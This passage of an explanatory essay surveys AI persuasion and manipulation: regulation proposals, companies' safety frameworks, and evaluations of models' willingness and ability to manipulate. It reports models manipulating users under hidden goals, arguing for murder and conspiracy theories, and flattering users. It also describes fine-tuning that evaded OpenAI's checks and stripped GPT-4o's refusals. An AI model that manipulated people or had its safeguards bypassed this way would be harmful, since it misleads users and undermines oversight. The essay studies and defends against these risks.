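The regulations' stated aims include national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). A government that reviews companion services before launch can influence their political content as well as how they treat lonely users. In a country with extensive censorship, a company would struggle to resist that influence.

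### Banning the feedback loop

In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who has worked on virtual and augmented reality, warned about conversational AI agents that pursue a sponsor's objective by adjusting their arguments to a person's reactions in real time. He has called for a ban on systems that do this to influence individuals.

The proposal is attractive because an authority could examine how the system worked, without having to prove harm or show that anyone changed their mind. But every useful conversation involves adjusting to what the other person says. If a homeowner says she is worried about the cost of a heat pump, a chatbot that keeps talking about noise becomes less helpful without becoming less manipulative. A ban applied literally could outlaw honest sales advice and chatbots that help smokers quit by responding to their excuses.

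A narrower ban could cover signals people do not choose to send, such as the heart rate and pupil measurements in the virtual-reality trial by Wei and colleagues. The AI Act already requires organisations that use emotion recognition based on bodily data to tell people they are doing so, but according to the European Commission, they don't have to disclose its purpose. A car dealer would have to tell a customer that a headset was reading her emotions, but not that the sales pitch depended on them.

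A law could also prohibit companies from choosing replies by how much they are likely to change a user's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues built a scoring model that did this. An inspector can look for a scoring model because it is a separate piece of software, unlike a vague tendency to persuade. The rule would need an exception for goals the user has chosen, or it would prevent a health app from selecting the reply most likely to help someone stop smoking. It would not cover models that had learned to persuade during training and no longer needed a separate scorer.

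### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would regulate the relationship between the company and the user. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding sensitive information about people should have duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers, who must not use what they learn against their patients or clients. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, similarly proposes prohibiting companies from using personal data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

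Such a duty would treat the three test cases differently from how Article 5 does. The party's chatbot would be free to argue, because nobody expects it to act as their adviser. The assistant with secret instructions would violate the duty even if it changed no votes, because it would be serving someone else while appearing to serve its user. The companion would violate the duty by using information about the widower's loneliness to sell him something, whatever the price. Helping a smoker to quit would be lawful because the smoker asked for help.

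Loyalty is also easier to test than harm. An inspector could compare an assistant's answers with and without a sale at stake, as in the earlier example of the student's essay. A consistent difference would be evidence of a conflict of interest, even if no user had complained.

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) raises a serious objection to giving companies a fiduciary duty to their users. Directors already have duties to shareholders, and companies funded by advertising make money from attention and data that their users might be better off keeping. A duty to users might achieve little if it were weak enough to leave that business model intact, and a stronger duty could require companies to adopt a different one.

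It is also unclear what loyalty requires when a user and their adviser disagree about the user's interests. The woman who plans to spend her savings on a café may want encouragement, but a loyal assistant would presumably still mention the quiet months she has not budgeted for. If she has heard the warning and decided to go ahead, though, repeating it in every conversation would also be a form of pressure.

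## What developers and users can do

Binding law doesn't cover most persuasion by chatbots, so the companies that build them decide how to handle it, and they disagree about how serious the risk is. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model develops them.

### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

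OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and stopped doing so in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if there is a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be impossible to cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

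OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit, without going through the criteria one by one. The last criterion is a likely obstacle, because opinions usually change gradually and other people can argue back. The definition of severe harm is another, since a chatbot that swung a national referendum would not meet it unless the result injured thousands of people or did enormous economic damage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways the company planned to handle persuasion: relying on its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards for tracing the origin of digital content. Such standards can help expose a fake video, but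 they do little for someone who already knows they are talking to an AI.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's term for risks that it studies but does not yet formally track. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's framework still covers one small part of the subject, since its research category for long-range autonomy includes models that can trick people when a cyberattack requires it.

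OpenAI added manipulation back to its rules in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements, including those of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. This voluntary code, which supports the AI Act, also names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and is probably the main reason for the change.

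The change is limited. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. There is a good argument for monitoring, because an influence campaign may consist of thousands of posts that look harmless until someone connects the accounts. But monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and outsiders can't easily check how well it works.

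OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the reason was that its models were becoming more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

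In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. Before releasing a model that reached the threshold, Google would have to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have it approved.

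Google recommends fairly strong protection against theft for such a model, but not its most expensive measures. It reasons that manipulation does damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Both companies therefore depend partly on defences they do not control.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold for persuasion because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

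### Testing ability and willingness

Developers can test how much a model can change what people think or do, which researchers call efficacy, and how readily it tries, which they call propensity. Suppose one model agrees to 2% of harmful requests to persuade someone and succeeds with 10% of the people it tries to persuade. A second model agrees to 90% of such requests but succeeds with only 3% of people. Out of 1,000 requests, each aimed at a different person, the first model persuades two people and the second persuades 27.

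A test of ability alone would make the first model look more dangerous. But if someone removed the safeguards from both models, the first would persuade 100 people and the second 30, and a test of willingness alone would not show this difference.

Google DeepMind has published results from both kinds of test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or invent information.

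A second language model searched the replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions had a hidden goal, so the 8.8% figure is not an estimate of how often these tactics appear in everyday use.

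More manipulation did not reliably mean more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views but not at reversing them. On supplements, only the manipulative version reversed more preferences than the cards did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model duller to talk to.

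Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to persuade people, while those that disparaged other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations. Gemini may, for example, have used appeals to guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

The results also varied by country. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the mostly British and American evidence on persuasion may not hold elsewhere. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind has released the materials so that others can repeat the study, and plans to examine audio, video and AI agents next.

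### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Researchers can test whether a chatbot would try to persuade someone to join a terrorist group, although they can't ethically test whether it could persuade volunteers to do so. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval for this purpose. The eval contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as murder and human trafficking.

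The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of one of these statements. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, in a conversation of three rounds. GPT-4o also judges whether each of the model's replies is an attempt to persuade. To check these judgments, three researchers labelled a sample of replies that deliberately included difficult cases. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on clearly harmful topics. It was poor at grading how strong an attempt was, so the researchers record only whether there was one.

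Every model argued for the harmless statements. The table shows how often models argued for the clearly harmful ones, including results from a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026).

| Model | Test | Attempts on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Most topics |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 59% |
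| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 30% |
| o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2025 | Very few |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | About 90%, or 25% when set to reason for longer |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Near zero |

GPT-4o's result is particularly revealing because it refused all 100 requests for direct help with the same acts. OpenAI had apparently trained it not to help with crimes, but had paid less attention to whether it would encourage people to commit them.

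Safeguards against persuasion were also easy to remove. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, using a method that evaded the company's checks. The model's refusal rate, which had ranged from 9% to 39% across five kinds of harmful act, fell to 2% or less for all of them.

Developers need to test every release for willingness to persuade people on harmful topics, since a fix in one model may not carry over to the next. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported their findings to Google and wrote in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was already more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions. This improvement was lost in Gemini 3 Pro. That model still made an attempt on 75% of the harmful topics after two sentences were removed from the test prompt,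 one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

A model that refuses to promote murder may still promote falsehoods. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests involving conspiracy theories or undermining human control. In the later experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted most instructions to promote a conspiracy theory, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always complied.

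The test has another limitation, which its creators acknowledge. It measures whether a model obeys an explicit instruction, so it can't show whether the model would manipulate someone without being told to, for instance by building trust over several weeks.

Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google's reading of its own results. Google reported at the release of Gemini 3 Pro that the model tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but that there was no evidence that it succeeded more. The odds that people reversed their view were more than double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the margins of error were so wide that the trial could easily have missed a real increase. Kowal and colleagues think the model probably did become more persuasive. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial was too imprecise to be strong evidence either way, and a larger one would be more useful than further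 argument.

Gausen ranks the available tests by the resources they require. Checking whether a model refuses requires the fewest, followed by simulated conversations, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysis of real chat logs and randomised trials with people. The Attempt to Persuade Eval takes 10 to 30 minutes to run on one model, so a lack of resources is no excuse for leaving it out. Human trials take much longer, and a company might reserve them for major releases.

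### Targeting the process of manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should pay more attention to how a model influences people, because most existing measures focus on the results. It distinguishes process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, such as lost money or injury.

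A developer can look for process harm before releasing a model, whereas outcome harm may become visible only after people have suffered it. Either can occur without the other. If a chatbot frightens a man into taking a supplement that happens to do him good, he suffers process harm but no outcome harm. In the researchers' example of the reverse, someone follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

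The researchers divide persuasion into six mechanisms and rank them by their risk of process harm:

- **Higher risk:** deception, and manipulative strategies such as threats or making people doubt their own perception.
- **Intermediate risk:** seeming human, building trust and rapport, and altering how choices appear, for example by setting a default.
- **Lower risk:** personalisation, because choosing reasons that matter to someone can respect their judgment. It can still make other mechanisms more effective, as when a chatbot directs frightening messages at an anxious person.

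El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this ranking "is not an exact science". They place selective use of facts in the intermediate group, although it can mislead as much as a lie, as with the savings account and its unmentioned withdrawal fee.

The simplest remedy is to instruct a model to avoid particular tactics. This takes almost no work but is unreliable. A developer can also train a classifier, a program that recognises a tactic in text. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and setting groups against each other. A company could use such classifiers to block replies or to penalise a model during training. Human ratings are a poor substitute because people may not notice manipulation or may enjoy it, as users did when an update made GPT-4o more flattering.

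Classifiers can also fail. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, one model replaced an obvious lie with a subtler form of manipulation. And a classifier designed to detect guilt trips will miss a false statistic in a calm, well-organised answer. Since chatbots persuade largely through factual claims, developers need to check accuracy too. This has some experimental support, as telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

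Researchers can also vary a single mechanism and measure its effect on users. Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 participants that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. The moderate versions produced the strongest attachment, so a company that made its chatbot somewhat less affectionate could make users more attached to it. Participants wanted more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations improved their mood briefly without lasting psychological or social benefits.

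### Defences for users and society

Turning off a chatbot's memory is the easiest precaution for a user. It is worth doing for privacy alone, since it limits what the company can draw on in later conversations. It is probably a weak defence against persuasion, because information about the user made little difference in the 19-model experiment and a chatbot without memory can still learn a good deal from the current conversation. A dashboard showing what a chatbot has inferred about its users would let them correct mistakes, but those corrections could also help the chatbot target its persuasion.

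The evidence for using a second AI to check the first is more encouraging. In the conspiracy experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-4o more than undid the first chatbot's effect, though under near-ideal conditions. In everyday use, people would have to suspect a problem before asking for a second opinion.

A checker that runs all the time would avoid this difficulty but could produce too many false alarms. Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative and the checker judges both manipulative and innocent replies correctly 84% of the time. Out of 10,000 replies, it would correctly flag 84 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 1,584 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only about 5% of its warnings would be right, so most people would soon ignore them.

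Users may find it more practical to ask a second assistant, before an important decision, what the first one left out. Someone opening a savings account could learn about a withdrawal fee this way. The second assistant should come from a different company, since a developer that gave one product a hidden aim could give it to another.

Schools and public campaigns can teach people to recognise manipulative tactics. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos that explained techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In a field trial on YouTube, the videos improved viewers' ability to recognise these techniques by about 5% on average. But *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed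 earlier studies of games with a similar purpose and found that players had mostly become more suspicious of all news, including accurate reports.

Both papers concern posts and headlines, and a conversation may be harder to resist. In the book-buying experiment, labels and a warning helped people spot promoted books but didn't clearly change which books they chose. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI's advantage shrank when participants argued back, so teaching people to do this might help more.

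Independent researchers could detect manipulation more easily with access to records of real conversations. Such access matters particularly for OpenAI's approach, which relies on monitoring that only the company can carry out. Researchers can get some data without a company's help, as Zaman and Garimella did when they collected ChatGPT histories directly from users.

If a chatbot manipulates its user in one conversation out of 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. They would need many more to find out which users it singles out. Chat logs also don't show whether anyone changed their mind, so researchers would have to survey some of the same users to find out.

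Wider access puts users' privacy at risk, because their messages often contain personal information and removing names does not make them anonymous. A safer arrangement would let approved researchers run analyses on the company's computers and take away only the totals. The company would still control which conversations were available, so an outside auditor would need to check that none had been left out.
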